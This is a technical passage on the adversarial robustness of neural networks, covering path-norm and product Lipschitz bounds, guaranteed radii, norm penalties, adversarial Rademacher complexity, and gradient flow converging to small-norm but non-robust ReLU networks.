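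For AlexNet, Szegedy and colleagues found upper bounds between 2.75 and 11 for the eight layers with weights. The product of these bounds is about 790,000, so it allows a perturbation of length 0.001 to move the scores by up to 790. The researchers found adversarial examples for every image they tried, but noted that "large bounds do not automatically translate into existence of adversarial examples".

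### The path norm as a Lipschitz bound

For ℓ∞ perturbations, the ℓ1 path norm gives a bound that is never worse than the product. Suppose no input coordinate changes by more than ε, and let the vector a_k hold the absolute changes in the outputs of layer k. A unit's weighted sum changes by at most the sum of its absolute weights times the changes in its inputs, and ReLU does not increase this. Coordinate by coordinate,

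a_1 ≤ ε·|W_1|1 and a_k ≤ |W_k|·a_(k−1).

Applying this at every layer gives, for a network with one output,

|f(x + δ) − f(x)| ≤ ε · |W_d| … |W_1|1 = ε × (ℓ1 path norm).

The proof repeats the pass that computes the path norm, but sets every input to ε instead of 1. For the small network f(x) = ReLU(3x₁ + 4x₂) − 2·ReLU(x₁), this gives a bound of 9ε, compared with 21ε from the product of operator norms.

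In *1-Path-Norm Regularization of Deep Neural Networks*, Latorre, Bonnet and colleagues state that, for any depth, the Lipschitz constant is at most the path norm, which is at most the product. For networks with one hidden layer, Latorre, Rolland and colleagues (2020) note in *Efficient Proximal Mapping of the 1-path-norm of Shallow Networks* that the path norm equals the product only if all hidden units have the same incoming ℓ1 norm. They call this the worst case for the path norm and expect the two bounds to differ drastically in practice.

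### From a Lipschitz constant to a radius

The guaranteed radius margin/L requires L to be a Lipschitz constant of the margin itself. With several classes, however, the known bound usually covers the whole vector of scores. Suppose a perturbation of length ‖δ‖ lowers the correct score by a and raises a rival's score by b. The margin between them falls by a + b, while the Euclidean bound on the scores only guarantees

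a² + b² ≤ L²‖δ‖².

The sum a + b is largest when a = b, and it then equals √2·L‖δ‖. Tsuzuku and colleagues conclude that no perturbation shorter than

margin / (√2·L)

can change the prediction. A margin of 3 and a constant of 10 therefore guarantee a radius of about 0.21.

They also give a version that uses the weights of the last layer. Let w_t and w_i be the last-layer weights of the correct class and a rival, and let L′ be the Lipschitz constant of the layers below. The difference between the two scores has a Lipschitz constant of at most L′·‖w_t − w_i‖, so the guaranteed radius is the smallest value of

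(F_t − F_i) / (L′·‖w_t − w_i‖)

over all rivals i, where F_t and F_i are the scores. Since ‖w_t − w_i‖ is at most √2 times the spectral norm of the last layer, this radius is never smaller than the one from the product bound. It is much larger if the two classes have similar weights. The path norm can use the same device for ℓ∞ perturbations, with w_t − w_i as the top weights of a network with one output.

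### Radii for the small network

At the input (−1, 2), the small network has A = 5 and B = 0, so its score is 5. An ℓ∞ attacker who lowers both coordinates by r reduces A to 5 − 7r and leaves B at zero. The score reaches zero at r = 5/7, or about 0.714. No smaller ℓ∞ perturbation can bring the score to zero, because the function's Lipschitz constant is 7.

| Bound on the ℓ∞ Lipschitz constant | Value | Guaranteed radius |
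|---|---|---|
| True constant | 7 | 0.714 |
| Path norm | 9 | 0.556 |
| Product of operator norms | 21 | 0.238 |
| Product after rescaling A by 10 | 147 | 0.034 |

The last two rows describe the same function, so rescaling makes the radius guaranteed by the product bound seven times smaller without making the network any easier to attack. The path norm guarantees a radius of 0.556 for both versions. *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias* (Kuang, Xu et al., 2026) proves that every ReLU network has an equivalent version with an arbitrarily large product bound.

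### Where the guarantee loses most

Tsuzuku and colleagues measured how much of the possible radius each step loses, using a small convolutional network for 28-by-28-pixel images. They compared their bound with the steepest slope they could find anywhere, then with the steepest slope near each image, and then with the shortest perturbation found by the DeepFool attack.

For a network trained in the usual way, the layer-by-layer bound was 39.9 times the global slope, and the global slope was 1.13 times the local one. DeepFool's perturbations were 1.82 times as long as the radius guaranteed by the local slope. The median guaranteed radius was 0.012, about one eightieth of the median attack length of 0.97. These ratios are estimates, because a search can miss both the steepest slope and the shortest attack, but they suggest that almost all the slack came from multiplying the bounds for each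 layer, and very little from using a global constant instead of a local one.

Kuang and colleagues cite comparisons in which the product bound was too large by factors ranging from 100 to more than 10²⁰. Besides rescaling, they describe three causes:

- **Dead units.** Let y = ReLU(1000x) and z = ReLU(−1000y). The product bound is a million, but y is never negative, so z is always zero and the true constant is 0. The path norm is also a million here, since it counts inactive paths too.
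- **Biases.** A bias decides where a unit switches on, and therefore whether the steep parts of different units coincide or cancel. Kuang and colleagues construct one-hidden-layer networks of width d in which changing only the biases moves the true constant between 0 and a value proportional to d. The product bound stays the same throughout.
- **Ill-conditioned weights.** A matrix is ill-conditioned if its largest singular value is many times its smallest non-zero one. The product bound uses only the largest singular value of each layer, even if the next layer shrinks the direction that this layer stretches most.

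### Tighter estimates and their cost

The layer norms are quick to compute. Power iteration finds a spectral norm by repeatedly multiplying a random vector by the matrix and its transpose. Tsuzuku and colleagues estimate that one such step per training update takes about as much computation as adding one example to the batch. The result approaches the norm from below, so a guarantee requires adding an error term. With a single random start, the result plus their error term can still be too low, but with 128 starts the probability of this is below 10⁻¹².

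Computing the whole network's Lipschitz constant exactly is much harder. Kuang and colleagues note that no efficient algorithm exists for networks in general and that exact methods, such as mixed-integer programming, take exponential time. In practice, researchers therefore mostly look for upper bounds that are tighter than the product.

One way to improve the bound is to use the signs of the paths, since a ReLU's output never falls when its input rises. In the small network, the paths from x₁ have the values 3 and −2. Each ReLU has a slope between 0 and 1, so the slope of f with respect to x₁ lies between −2 and 3. The path norm adds the absolute values and gets 3 + 2 = 5. The largest possible slope for x₂ is 4, so the improved bound is 3 + 4 = 7, the true constant. Biswas uses a related idea for networks in which units come in pairs, ReLU(z) and −ReLU(−z). Only one of the two can be active,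 so his bound takes the larger of their absolute outgoing weights instead of the sum.

LipSDP, a method from 2019, applies the same property to Euclidean lengths. For any two inputs, let Δz be the difference in a unit's weighted sum and Δa the difference in its output. The two have the same sign and Δa is no larger, so Δa(Δz − Δa) ≥ 0. LipSDP gives each unit a multiplier t ≥ 0 and looks for the smallest L such that

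L²‖Δx‖² − (Δf)² ≥ Σ 2t·Δa(Δz − Δa)

for all possible differences. The right-hand side is never negative, so |Δf| is at most L‖Δx‖. Finding the best multipliers is a semidefinite program, a type of convex optimisation problem in which a matrix must have no negative eigenvalues. For the small network, multipliers of 1 for A and 50/3 for B prove the true Euclidean constant of 5, whereas the product of spectral norms is about 11.3. The guaranteed Euclidean radius at (−1, 2) rises from 0.44 to 1, which is exactly the distance at which the score reaches zero.

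The matrix grows with depth, which makes LipSDP slow and causes it to use a lot of memory on deep networks. According to *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (2026), a family of methods called ECLipsE is much more efficient but does not always reach the best bound possible with LipSDP. *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) instead uses analytical solutions of a matrix inequality.

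Kuang and colleagues compared bounds and running times on a three-layer network of width 100, trained on MNIST. The product bound was 26.78, and ECLipsE lowered it to 17.88 in 4 minutes and 46 seconds. Searching for the rescaling with the smallest product gave 21.94 in 31 seconds, which is more than half of the improvement in about a tenth of the time. Semidefinite methods also leave out the biases, so their bounds have to hold for the worst possible biases.

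Local methods do account for biases. Bound propagation starts from the set of inputs the attacker can reach and computes a range for every unit. In the small network, the input (2, 1) has a score of 6. Under an ℓ∞ perturbation of up to 1.2, unit A stays between 1.6 and 18.4 and unit B between 0.8 and 3.2. Both units are always active, so f has slopes of 1 and 4 throughout the region and a local constant of 5. This guarantees a radius of 6/5 = 1.2, which is exact, while the global constant of 7 guarantees only 0.857. However, bound propagation needs a new calculation for every input, and its ranges become uninformative when the region is large.

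### Large norms without fragility

*Large Norms of CNN Layers Do Not Hurt Adversarial Robustness* (Liang and Huang, 2020) shows with two constructions that large layer norms do not necessarily make a network easy to attack. Many papers have also assumed that they do, which is the reverse of the three-step argument.

Their first construction shows that layer norms can be large even when the network's global Lipschitz constant is 0. All the weight matrices are diagonal, so each coordinate passes through the network on its own. One layer has non-zero weights only for some coordinates, and the next has them only for others. No coordinate gets through both layers, so the output is always zero, however large the non-zero weights are. This network is useless as a classifier, but one could add its units to a useful network without changing any output. The path norm is also 0, so the example reveals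 a weakness only in measures that treat each layer separately.

The other construction increases the global Lipschitz constant without changing the local ones near the data. Suppose any two inputs from different classes are more than 2ε apart. The regions within ε of each class then do not touch, and a large enough network can come within 0.1 of the right class number everywhere in them. If the prediction is the class number nearest to the output, this network has perfect robust accuracy at size ε. Liang and Huang also require the network to take values near −1.1 and 0.1 on two further regions, far from the data and separated by a tiny gap. The output has to change by at least 1 across the gap, so the global Lipschitz constant grows without limit as the gap shrinks.

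The steep part of this network lies outside the range of valid inputs, so an attacker who must produce a real image cannot use it. The construction proves that a network can be robust without a small global constant, but not that the steep parts of trained networks are equally harmless. In the ordinary network that Tsuzuku and colleagues measured, the slopes near the images were almost as steep as the steepest they found anywhere.

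A global limit can also rule out functions that a task requires. As Liang and Huang note, the function 1/x has slopes as steep as 4 between 0.5 and 1, so no function with Lipschitz constant 1 can fit it well there.

### Norm penalties under attack

Liang and Huang tested the idea on CIFAR-10 with four convolutional networks. They reduced the layer norms with weight decay, singular value clipping, or "norm decay", a penalty on each layer's ℓ1 or ℓ∞ operator norm. They then attacked the networks with ℓ∞ perturbations from AutoAttack, a collection of attacks. At the usual perturbation sizes of 4/255 and 8/255, robust accuracy was close to zero for every network and method.

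The differences became visible only at size 1/255. The table gives test accuracy, then robust accuracy, in percent, for strong versions of each penalty.

| Network | No penalty | Weight decay 0.01 | Singular values at most 0.5 | ℓ1 norm decay 0.01 | ℓ∞ norm decay 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11 | 90.4 / 60.2 | 91.6 / 56.3 | 87.6 / 48.8 | 88.1 / 56.5 | 91.8 / 56.9 |
| ResNet-18 | 93.2 / 37.0 | 94.3 / 28.2 | 93.6 / 35.2 | 92.5 / 24.5 | 93.0 / 20.0 |
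| SENet-18 | 93.1 / 35.7 | 94.2 / 23.5 | 93.8 / 30.5 | 92.3 / 33.6 | 93.0 / 28.6 |
| RegNetX-200MF | 91.8 / 34.8 | 93.6 / 23.7 | 93.9 / 27.7 | 93.7 / 29.2 | 93.4 / 23.2 |

Robust accuracy fell in all 16 cases, by 2 to 17 percentage points, while test accuracy rose in 10. Milder penalties had smaller effects and sometimes helped. With singular values of at most 1.5, ResNet-18 improved to 94.2% test accuracy and 43.2% robust accuracy. The harm did not grow steadily with the penalty, since a limit of 0.1 gave the same network a robust accuracy of 44.1%. The figures come with no measure of spread over repeated runs, so differences of one or two points mean little.

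Weight decay and singular values concern Euclidean lengths, whereas the attack limited the ℓ∞ norm. This mismatch does not explain the result, because the penalty on the ℓ∞ operator norm matches the attack and still lowered robust accuracy for all four networks. The penalties left out the batch normalisation layers, whose norms grew sharply in some runs, but capping these norms left robust accuracy about the same in most settings.

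Liang and Huang suggest that a network under a norm penalty may have to become steeper near the data to stay accurate. They did not measure local Lipschitz constants or margins, so they did not test this explanation. The penalties may also have reduced the margins by more than they reduced the slopes.

They also measured networks after adversarial training, in which the network learns from perturbed examples. Three versions of this method gave much higher robust accuracy at perturbation size 8/255, yet the layers' ℓ∞ norms were similar to or larger than those of ordinary networks. Small layer norms are therefore not necessary for robustness in practice. But the comparison does not show whether the networks' Lipschitz constants were large, because layer norms can change without changing the function.

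Another of their tests is less informative. They attacked a published network with orthogonal layers, whose spectral norms are at most 1, and found a robust accuracy of 8.4% against ℓ∞ perturbations of size 8/255. On a CIFAR-10 image, such a perturbation can have a Euclidean length of 1.74. A limit on spectral norms gives no guarantee at that distance unless the margin is large enough.

### Small weights and large normalised margins

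A small norm alone does not guarantee a large radius of robustness, because the radius depends on the norm relative to the margin. Dividing all the weights of the small network by 10 reduces its score at (−1, 2) from 5 to 0.05 and its Lipschitz constant from 7 to 0.07. The ratio is still 5/7, and no prediction changes. In a network of d layers without biases, multiplying every weight by c > 0 multiplies the margins, the path norm and the product bound by c^d, so every guaranteed radius stays the same.

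Training can also increase the norm and the margins together, as in the AlexNet experiments of Bartlett and colleagues. A larger product of norms late in training therefore does not by itself mean that the network has become easier to attack.

A penalty on the weights during training does more than rescale them, because the usual loss rewards large margins and training has to balance the two. Szegedy and colleagues trained linear classifiers on MNIST with three strengths of weight decay. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, they measured the average change per pixel that brought training accuracy down to zero. As weight decay rose from 0.0001 to 1, this change increased from 0.062 to 0.14, but test error also rose from 7.4% to 20%.

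Tsuzuku and colleagues instead trained networks to increase the ratio of margin to Lipschitz constant. Their method adds √2·cL to the score of every wrong class, where L is the current Lipschitz bound and c is the desired radius. An example then counts as correct only if its guaranteed radius is at least c. On the small network, the median guaranteed radius rose from 0.012 to 1.02, which is larger than 0.97, the median size of the attacks that had fooled the ordinary network. The bound also became much tighter, at only 1.42 times the steepest slope they found.

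The experiment compared this method with ordinary norm penalties on a 16-layer residual network for SVHN. Parseval networks, one of the alternatives, keep weight matrices close to orthogonal. The table shows accuracy in percent under Euclidean attacks of three sizes.

| Attack size | Lipschitz-margin training | Weight decay | Spectral norm penalty | Parseval network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 96.4 | 98.3 | 98.3 | 98.3 |
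| 0.2 | 86.9 | 72.4 | 73.7 | 71.4 |
| 0.5 | 55.1 | 21.0 | 20.4 | 17.9 |
| 1.0 | 17.7 | 2.0 | 1.4 | 0.9 |

The penalties on spectral norms did no better than weight decay, while training for the ratio more than doubled robust accuracy against attacks of size 0.5 and lowered ordinary accuracy by about two points. Part of the advantage may come from the normalisation layers, which Lipschitz-margin training constrains and the other methods do not. The attack ran for 100 iterations without random restarts, so a stronger one might lower all of the robust accuracies. The proven radius was just over 0.029 for more than half of the test images, far smaller than the attacks in the table.

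## Bounds on the error under attack

A guaranteed radius applies to a single input. Even if every training image has a large radius, new images may lie much closer to the decision boundary. Robustness therefore has its own generalisation gap, which is the error under attack on new data minus that on the training data.

This robust gap can be much larger than the ordinary one. *Rademacher Complexity for Adversarially Robust Generalization* (Yin, Ramchandran and Bartlett, 2018) cites an adversarially trained residual network whose accuracy under attack was about 96% on the CIFAR-10 training images but only 47% on the test images. *Adversarial Rademacher Complexity of Deep Neural Networks* (Xiao, Fan and colleagues, 2026) reports that methods from 2020 and 2021 narrowed the gap, with about 80% accuracy on training images and 60% on test images.

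### Complexity with an attacker

With two classes, the attacker moves each input x to the point x′ within distance ε that has the smallest margin. The adversarial loss is the loss at that point. The adversarial Rademacher complexity is the usual average over coin tosses, with worst-case margins in place of ordinary outputs:

Rad_ε(F) = E [ max over f in F of (1/m) Σ s_i · min over x′ of y_i f(x′) ].

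The usual guarantee then holds for the error under attack on new data, except that Rad_ε(F) replaces Rad(F) and the training term is the share of training examples whose worst-case margin is at most ρ. This share is hard to compute for deep networks because an actual attack may miss the worst perturbation.

### Linear classifiers

For a linear classifier, the worst-case margin is y(w·x) − ε‖w‖_*, where ‖w‖_* is the dual norm. The correlation with the coin tosses therefore splits into two parts:

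w·u − εv‖w‖_*, with u = (1/m) Σ s_i y_i x_i and v = (1/m) Σ s_i.

The first part gives the ordinary Rademacher complexity. In the second, every example has the same penalty ε‖w‖_*, so only the average coin v matters, and its typical size is 1/√m. If v is negative, the maximum favours weights with a large dual norm. If v is positive, it favours small weights, and w = 0 removes the penalty altogether. Only half of the coin tosses therefore add to the bound. If D is the largest dual norm in the class,

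Rad_ε(F) ≤ Rad(F) + εD/(2√m).

An attack also never reduces the complexity. Reversing all the coins and the sign of w leaves w·u unchanged but reverses the sign of the penalty term, so the complexity is the same with +εv‖w‖_* as with −εv‖w‖_*. The average of the two maxima is at least the maximum of w·u, whose expectation is Rad(F). By a similar argument, Awasthi and colleagues show that the complexity is at least εD/(2√(2m)), so the attack term is correct up to a constant.

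### When the input dimension enters

The size of D depends on which norm limits the weights. If their ℓp norm is at most B and the attack has a limited ℓr norm, then for n input coordinates

D = B · max(1, n^(1 − 1/r − 1/p)).

Yin and colleagues proved the result for ℓ∞ attacks, and Awasthi and colleagues extended it to all ℓr attacks. The table gives D/B for 28 × 28 pixel images (n = 784).

| Limit on the weights | ℓ1 attack | ℓ2 attack | ℓ∞ attack |
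|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 norm | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| ℓ2 norm | 1 | 1 | 28 |
| ℓ∞ norm | 1 | 28 | 784 |

With B = 1, ε = 0.1 and 10,000 examples, an ℓ∞ attack adds at most 0.0005 to the complexity under an ℓ1 limit, but up to 0.014 under an ℓ2 limit. The added term does not depend on the dimension when 1/r + 1/p ≥ 1. Awasthi and colleagues therefore recommend regularising with the dual norm of the attack, or with an ℓp norm that has a smaller p.

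An ℓ1 limit helps only if some accurate classifier has a small ℓ1 norm. If all 784 weights equal 0.01, the tightest ℓ2 and ℓ1 limits both give D = 7.84. If only one of the 784 weights is nonzero and equals 0.28, the ℓ2 limit still gives 7.84, but the ℓ1 limit gives 0.28.

Yin and colleagues tested the effect of dimension by adversarially training linear classifiers on MNIST. They made versions of the images with 196, 784 and 3,136 pixels, all with the same Euclidean length, and found that the robust gap grew with the number of pixels. The bound predicts this growth, since √n rises from 14 to 28 to 56. But the pixels in the enlarged images are half as bright as in the originals, so an ℓ∞ attack of the same size is stronger relative to the image.

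A second experiment used 1,000 random training images and an ℓ1 penalty. Stronger penalties reduced the robust gap, both here and in a four-layer network trained on all of MNIST. These results concern only the gap, which can also shrink because a network fits the training data less well.

Accuracy under attack sometimes does require more data, so this requirement is not always a weakness of the bounds. Yin and colleagues cite a result by Schmidt and colleagues on distinguishing two spherical Gaussian distributions in n dimensions. A constant number of examples is enough for ordinary accuracy, but accuracy under attack requires a number proportional to √n. The VC dimension does not reflect this difference, because for linear classifiers it does not increase under attack.

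### Networks with one hidden layer

ReLU networks have the same problem with dimension, since they can reproduce a linear classifier through z = ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z). Suppose the product of spectral norms is at most S and all inputs have Euclidean length R. Yin and colleagues prove that under an ℓ∞ attack the adversarial complexity is at least a constant times

S(R + ε√n)/√m.

Here ε√n is the Euclidean length of the largest ℓ∞ perturbation. By contrast, the ordinary spectral bound of Bartlett and colleagues depends only logarithmically on the input dimension.

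Upper bounds are harder to prove because a network has no simple formula for the worst perturbation. Yin and colleagues replaced the adversarial loss with a surrogate, an upper bound on it computed by a semidefinite program. For networks with one hidden layer, their error bound has no explicit dependence on dimension if the sum of the absolute first-layer weights is bounded. It limits the robust error, but its training term uses the surrogate loss, which can be much larger than the true adversarial loss. Xiao and colleagues object that such bounds therefore do not limit the robust generalization gap.

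Awasthi and colleagues bounded the true adversarial loss for one hidden layer of h units. Besides the dimension factor from the linear case, their bound contains a factor of

1 + √(n(h + 1)·log 36).

For 784 inputs and 100 hidden units, this factor is about 534, and no choice of weight norm removes it. They derived a second bound for ReLU networks that replaces the factor with a count of activation patterns. An activation pattern is the set of hidden units whose weighted sums are positive for a given attacked input, and the bound grows with the number of different patterns across the training set. They can limit that number only under further assumptions.

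### Why peeling fails in deeper networks

The peeling proof removes a network's top layer and continues with the shallower network on the same training inputs. Under attack, however, the inputs depend on the removed layer.

The small network f(x) = ReLU(3x₁ + 4x₂) − 2·ReLU(x₁) shows that the attack that most lowers a network's output can differ from the one that most lowers a hidden unit. At (2, 1), both hidden units are active. A Euclidean attack of size 0.5 lowers the first hidden unit most by moving the input by (−0.3, −0.4), but lowers f most by moving it by about (−0.12, −0.49), because the second hidden unit partly cancels the effect of x₁. After peeling, the proof has the hidden unit's output at the input that was attacked to lower f, but the adversarial complexity of the shallower network requires its output at the input that was attacked to lower the hidden unit itself.

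The covering argument has the same difficulty because it compares nearby networks on the same data, whereas under attack each network has its own worst inputs.

### One input for two networks

Xiao and colleagues found a way to compare two networks at the same input. Let ℓ_f(x) and ℓ_g(x) be the losses of networks f and g at x, with their largest values within the attacker's reach at x_f and x_g. Suppose f has the larger worst-case loss. Since g's loss at x_f cannot exceed its loss at x_g,

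ℓ_f(x_f) − ℓ_g(x_g) ≤ ℓ_f(x_f) − ℓ_g(x_f).

The difference between the worst-case losses is therefore at most the difference between the ordinary losses at x_f. If g has the larger worst-case loss, the same bound holds with x_g in place of x_f. Xiao and colleagues call this shared input an intermediate adversarial example. This argument works without a formula for the attack.

One obstacle remains, because the shared input changes with the pair of networks. Bartlett and colleagues cover the outputs of each layer on fixed data, which is no longer possible. Xiao and colleagues instead cover the weight matrices themselves. If each matrix W_i has norm at most M_i and lies within δ_i of a matrix on the list, the output changes by at most

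(R + ε) · ΠM_j · Σ(δ_i/M_i)

at every input of length at most R + ε, wherever the attacker moves it. The price is a much longer list. Covering a matrix with k entries takes up to (3M_i/δ_i)^k matrices, so the logarithm of the list's length grows in proportion to the number of weights.

### The bounds for deep networks

Let P be the total number of weights, d the depth, and R the largest ℓr norm of any training input, where ℓr is also the norm of the attack. Suppose the loss has a Lipschitz constant of 1, as ReLU does. If M_i limits the Frobenius norm of layer i, the adversarial Rademacher complexity of the loss is at most

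(24/√m) · max(1, n^(1/2 − 1/r)) · (R + ε) · √(P·log(3d)) · ΠM_i.

A second version limits each layer's per-unit ℓ1 norm, also written as the (1,∞) norm, and has the same form without the dimension factor. That factor is about 55 for an ℓ∞ attack on CIFAR-10 images, which have 3,072 coordinates. With several classes and a margin of ρ, the constant 24 in the Frobenius bound becomes 48/ρ.

The factor √P brings back the dependence on network size that norm-based capacity control was meant to avoid. Doubling the width of every layer while keeping the norms the same roughly doubles the bound. For a network with 10 layers, 1,000 inputs, 1,000 units in each hidden layer and one output, 24·√(P·log(3d)) is about 130,000, whereas the corresponding factor in the ordinary Frobenius bound of Golowich and colleagues is 4.7.

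Xiao and colleagues also prove a lower bound of a constant times

(R + ε) · ΠM_i / √m.

The bound contains the norm product and the attack size, but not the width or depth. The proof uses a particular dataset and the identity activation, so the network is linear and each hidden layer passes on a single number. The result does not directly cover ReLU networks, and it leaves open whether a better proof could remove the factor √P.

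*Adversarial generalization of unfolding (model-based) networks* (2025) reports a tighter bound, with a better dependence on attack size and depth, for networks whose layers imitate the steps of an iterative algorithm. The bound uses a surrogate loss based on the fast gradient sign method, so it does not cover the strongest possible attack. Xiao and colleagues regard tighter norm-based bounds for practical networks as an open problem, with or without an attacker. Their own bounds exceed 10⁹ for the image networks they trained.

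### Norms after adversarial training

These bounds are far too large to guarantee anything, but their norm terms might explain why adversarial training produces a larger gap. Xiao and colleagues trained 88 VGG networks, which are plain convolutional networks, on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The attack was projected gradient descent, which takes repeated gradient steps while keeping the perturbation within a limit, here 8/255 per pixel. The table shows their results for the 19-layer network on CIFAR-10.

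| Training and test condition | Training error | Test error | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, no attack | 0% | 10.45% | 10.45 |
| Ordinary training, under attack | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Adversarial training, no attack | 0% | 26.34% | 26.34 |
| Adversarial training, under attack | 0.02% | 58.92% | 58.90 |

The gap of zero only reflects that the ordinary network fails on every attacked image, including those it trained on.

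The product of Frobenius norms divided by the margin was consistently larger after adversarial training, as was the same ratio with (1,∞) norms. Most of the difference came from the norms, since the margins were only modestly smaller. This agrees with the larger gap without an attack, 26.34 points compared with 10.45. But adversarial training changes much more than the norms, so the comparison cannot establish that larger norms caused the larger gap.

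The adversarially trained network's gap rises from 26.34 to 58.90 points under attack. The norms cannot explain this rise, because both gaps were measured with the same weights. Xiao and colleagues attribute it to the other factors in their bound. But with pixel values between 0 and 1, an ℓ∞ attack of 8/255 makes R + ε only about 3% larger than R. Almost all of the remaining increase in the bound comes from the width and depth factors, which may be an artifact of the proof. Margins are also smaller under attack, but the analysis uses the same margin for both gaps, so it does not isolate this effect.

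Changing the weight decay tests the role of the norms more directly. During adversarial training, stronger weight decay reduced both the norm product and the robust gap, but it also raised the training error. The gap was smallest at intermediate strengths, between about 0.003 and 0.007. At 0.009, the training and test errors were both 90%, the chance level for ten classes. The smallest weight norm that Xiao and colleagues recorded with adversarial training was 6.01 × 10¹², about three times the 1.90 × 10¹² of ordinary training.

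They suggest that networks with small norms cannot fit the attacked training images, and that this forces adversarial training towards larger weights. They did not test this explanation on a large scale. In their experiments, networks with smaller norm products generalised better on unperturbed images, but the ordinary VGG-19 network misclassified every test image under attack.

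## Small-norm solutions that are not robust

Xiao and colleagues observed that ordinary training produced networks with relatively small weights and good accuracy but no robustness. Theorems about two-layer ReLU networks describe the same combination. On certain datasets, training leads to networks that generalise well, but the same small perturbation flips nearly all their predictions. A robust network exists for the same data, but it requires larger weights.

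### Implicit norm minimisation

Many sets of weights fit a training set perfectly, and the training algorithm determines which one we get. Its tendency to find some solutions rather than others, without any explicit penalty, is called its implicit bias.

The best-understood case is gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. It applies to homogeneous networks, where multiplying all weights and biases by α > 0 multiplies the output by a fixed power of α. For a two-layer ReLU network, that power is 2. Suppose gradient flow minimises the exponential loss e^(−y·f(x)) or the logistic loss log(1 + e^(−y·f(x))), and at some point classifies every training example correctly with a small enough loss. Lyu and Li, in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2019), and Ji and Telgarsky proved that the weights then grow without limit, while their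 direction converges to that of a stationary point of the problem

minimise ½‖θ‖² subject to y_i f(x_i) ≥ 1 for every training example i,

where θ lists all weights and biases. Only the direction matters for the predictions.

A stationary point satisfies the first-order conditions for a minimum (the KKT conditions), but it need not be a minimum, so gradient flow may miss the smallest norm. For a hidden unit with outgoing weight v_j, the conditions give its incoming weights and bias as

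w_j = v_j Σ λ_i y_i x_i and b_j = v_j Σ λ_i y_i.

The sums cover the examples that activate the unit, and may include a fraction of those exactly at its threshold. The multipliers λ_i are never negative, and are zero for examples with a margin above 1.

For a linear classifier, the same problem gives the support vector machine, which is the most robust linear classifier against Euclidean attacks on separable data. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022) proved in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* that this robustness can fail badly to carry over to ReLU networks.

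### Nearly orthogonal training points

Their theorem concerns m training inputs in d dimensions, each of length √d. If a is the largest absolute inner product between two of them, m must be at most (d + 1)/(3(a + 1)), so the inputs are nearly orthogonal. Let c be the share of examples in the smaller class. At every stationary point, whatever the width of the network, there is a vector

z = η Σ y_i x_i, of length at most a constant times √(d/(c²m)),

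that flips every training example. Subtracting z from a positive example lowers its score to −1 or less, and adding z to a negative example raises its score to at least 1. The vector's direction depends only on the training data, so the same attack works on every network that gradient flow might find.

A much more robust network exists if, for some c′ below 1, no inner product between two distinct inputs exceeds c′d in absolute value. It has one hidden unit per example and classifies every example correctly, and changing the classification of any example takes a perturbation longer than (1 − c′)√d/4. No network can improve on this by more than a constant factor, because the inputs are at most 2√d apart. For about √d random points on the sphere, the perturbation z has length of order d^(1/4), up to logarithmic factors. With d = 10,000 and ignoring constants, z has length 10, whereas the more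 robust network withstands perturbations of length 100.

An example with exactly orthogonal points shows why small norms and robustness conflict. Let d = 10,000, and let input x_i have the value 100 in coordinate i and zero elsewhere. The first 5,000 inputs are positive and the rest negative. Three networks give every example a margin of exactly 1:

- **Separate units with biases:** Σ y_j ReLU(2x_j·x/d − 1).
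- **Separate units without biases:** Σ y_j ReLU(x_j·x/d).
- **Two units:** ReLU(u·x) − ReLU(w·x), where u is the sum of the positive inputs divided by d, and w is the same for the negative ones.

The table gives the sum of squared weights and biases after the best rescaling, the Euclidean Lipschitz constant, and how far a training input must move before its score reaches zero.

| Network | Sum of squares | Global Lipschitz constant | Distance to a score of zero |
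|---|---|---|---|
| Separate units with biases | 20,004 | 2 | 50 |
| Separate units without biases | 200 | 1 | 1.41 |
| Two units | 2.83 | 1 | 1 |

In the first network, each input activates only its own unit and is at a distance of 50 from activating any other. The slope near the input is therefore only 0.02. But the biases increase the norm, both directly and because the incoming weights have to double to offset them. Vardi and colleagues use the first two networks to show that removing the biases lowers the norm and makes the network less robust. Merging the units of each class lowers the norm much further.

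Without biases, every input lies at the threshold of the other class's units. An attacker can then move a positive input slightly towards all 5,000 negative examples and away from all the positive ones at once. For the two-unit network, changing every coordinate by 0.01 in this way brings the score to zero.

The example is consistent with the guaranteed radius margin/L. The two small-norm networks have a guaranteed radius of 1, but this is only a hundredth of the length of the inputs. The robust network's global Lipschitz constant guarantees a radius of only 0.5, although the true distance is 50. Its norm and this constant are both larger than those of the fragile networks, and it is robust only because its steep regions lie far from the data.

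The example has about three times as many points as the theorem allows. The theorem's proof covers the stationary points themselves, and first shows that every data point has a margin of exactly 1. Moving a positive data point by −z does not increase the output of any positive unit (one with a positive outgoing weight). The negative units may be inactive at first, but the formulas for w_j and b_j limit how far below their thresholds they can be. A short first part of the perturbation brings them to their thresholds, and the rest activates them strongly enough to lower the score by at least 2. The robust network avoids this with strongly negative biases, which the stationarity conditions rule out.

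Vardi and colleagues also trained networks on random points with random labels in d dimensions, with d between 100 and 1,000 and up to d^1.5 examples, far more than the theorem allows. A perturbation much shorter than √d, along a single direction, still flipped the predictions for all the examples with nearly the smallest margin, which made up at least 92% of the training set. Increasing the width from 100 to 8,000 units made almost no difference.

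### Clusters and new data

Random labels leave nothing to generalise, and the theorem covers only attacks on training examples. Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, removed both limitations by replacing the individual points with clusters. Each of k clusters has a centre of length √d and a single label, and its examples are the centre plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ ≤ 1 in every coordinate. If a is now the largest absolute inner product between two centres, the data must satisfy

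k(a + 4σ√d·ln d + 1) ≤ (d − 4σ√d·ln d + 1)/10.

With at least k·(ln d)² training examples, which is enough to include every cluster, three results hold with high probability in high dimensions:

- Every stationary point has a small error on new examples, however wide the network is.
- Some network with one unit per cluster also classifies new examples correctly, and flipping its predictions takes a perturbation longer than √d/8.
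- At every stationary point, one vector of length at most a constant times √(d/(c²k)) flips almost all new examples, where c is the share of clusters in the smaller class.

The sample size also has an upper limit, but this limit grows faster than any power of d. If both classes keep a fixed share of the clusters, the gap between the second and third results grows as √k. If the number of clusters is constant, the two results have the same order of magnitude.

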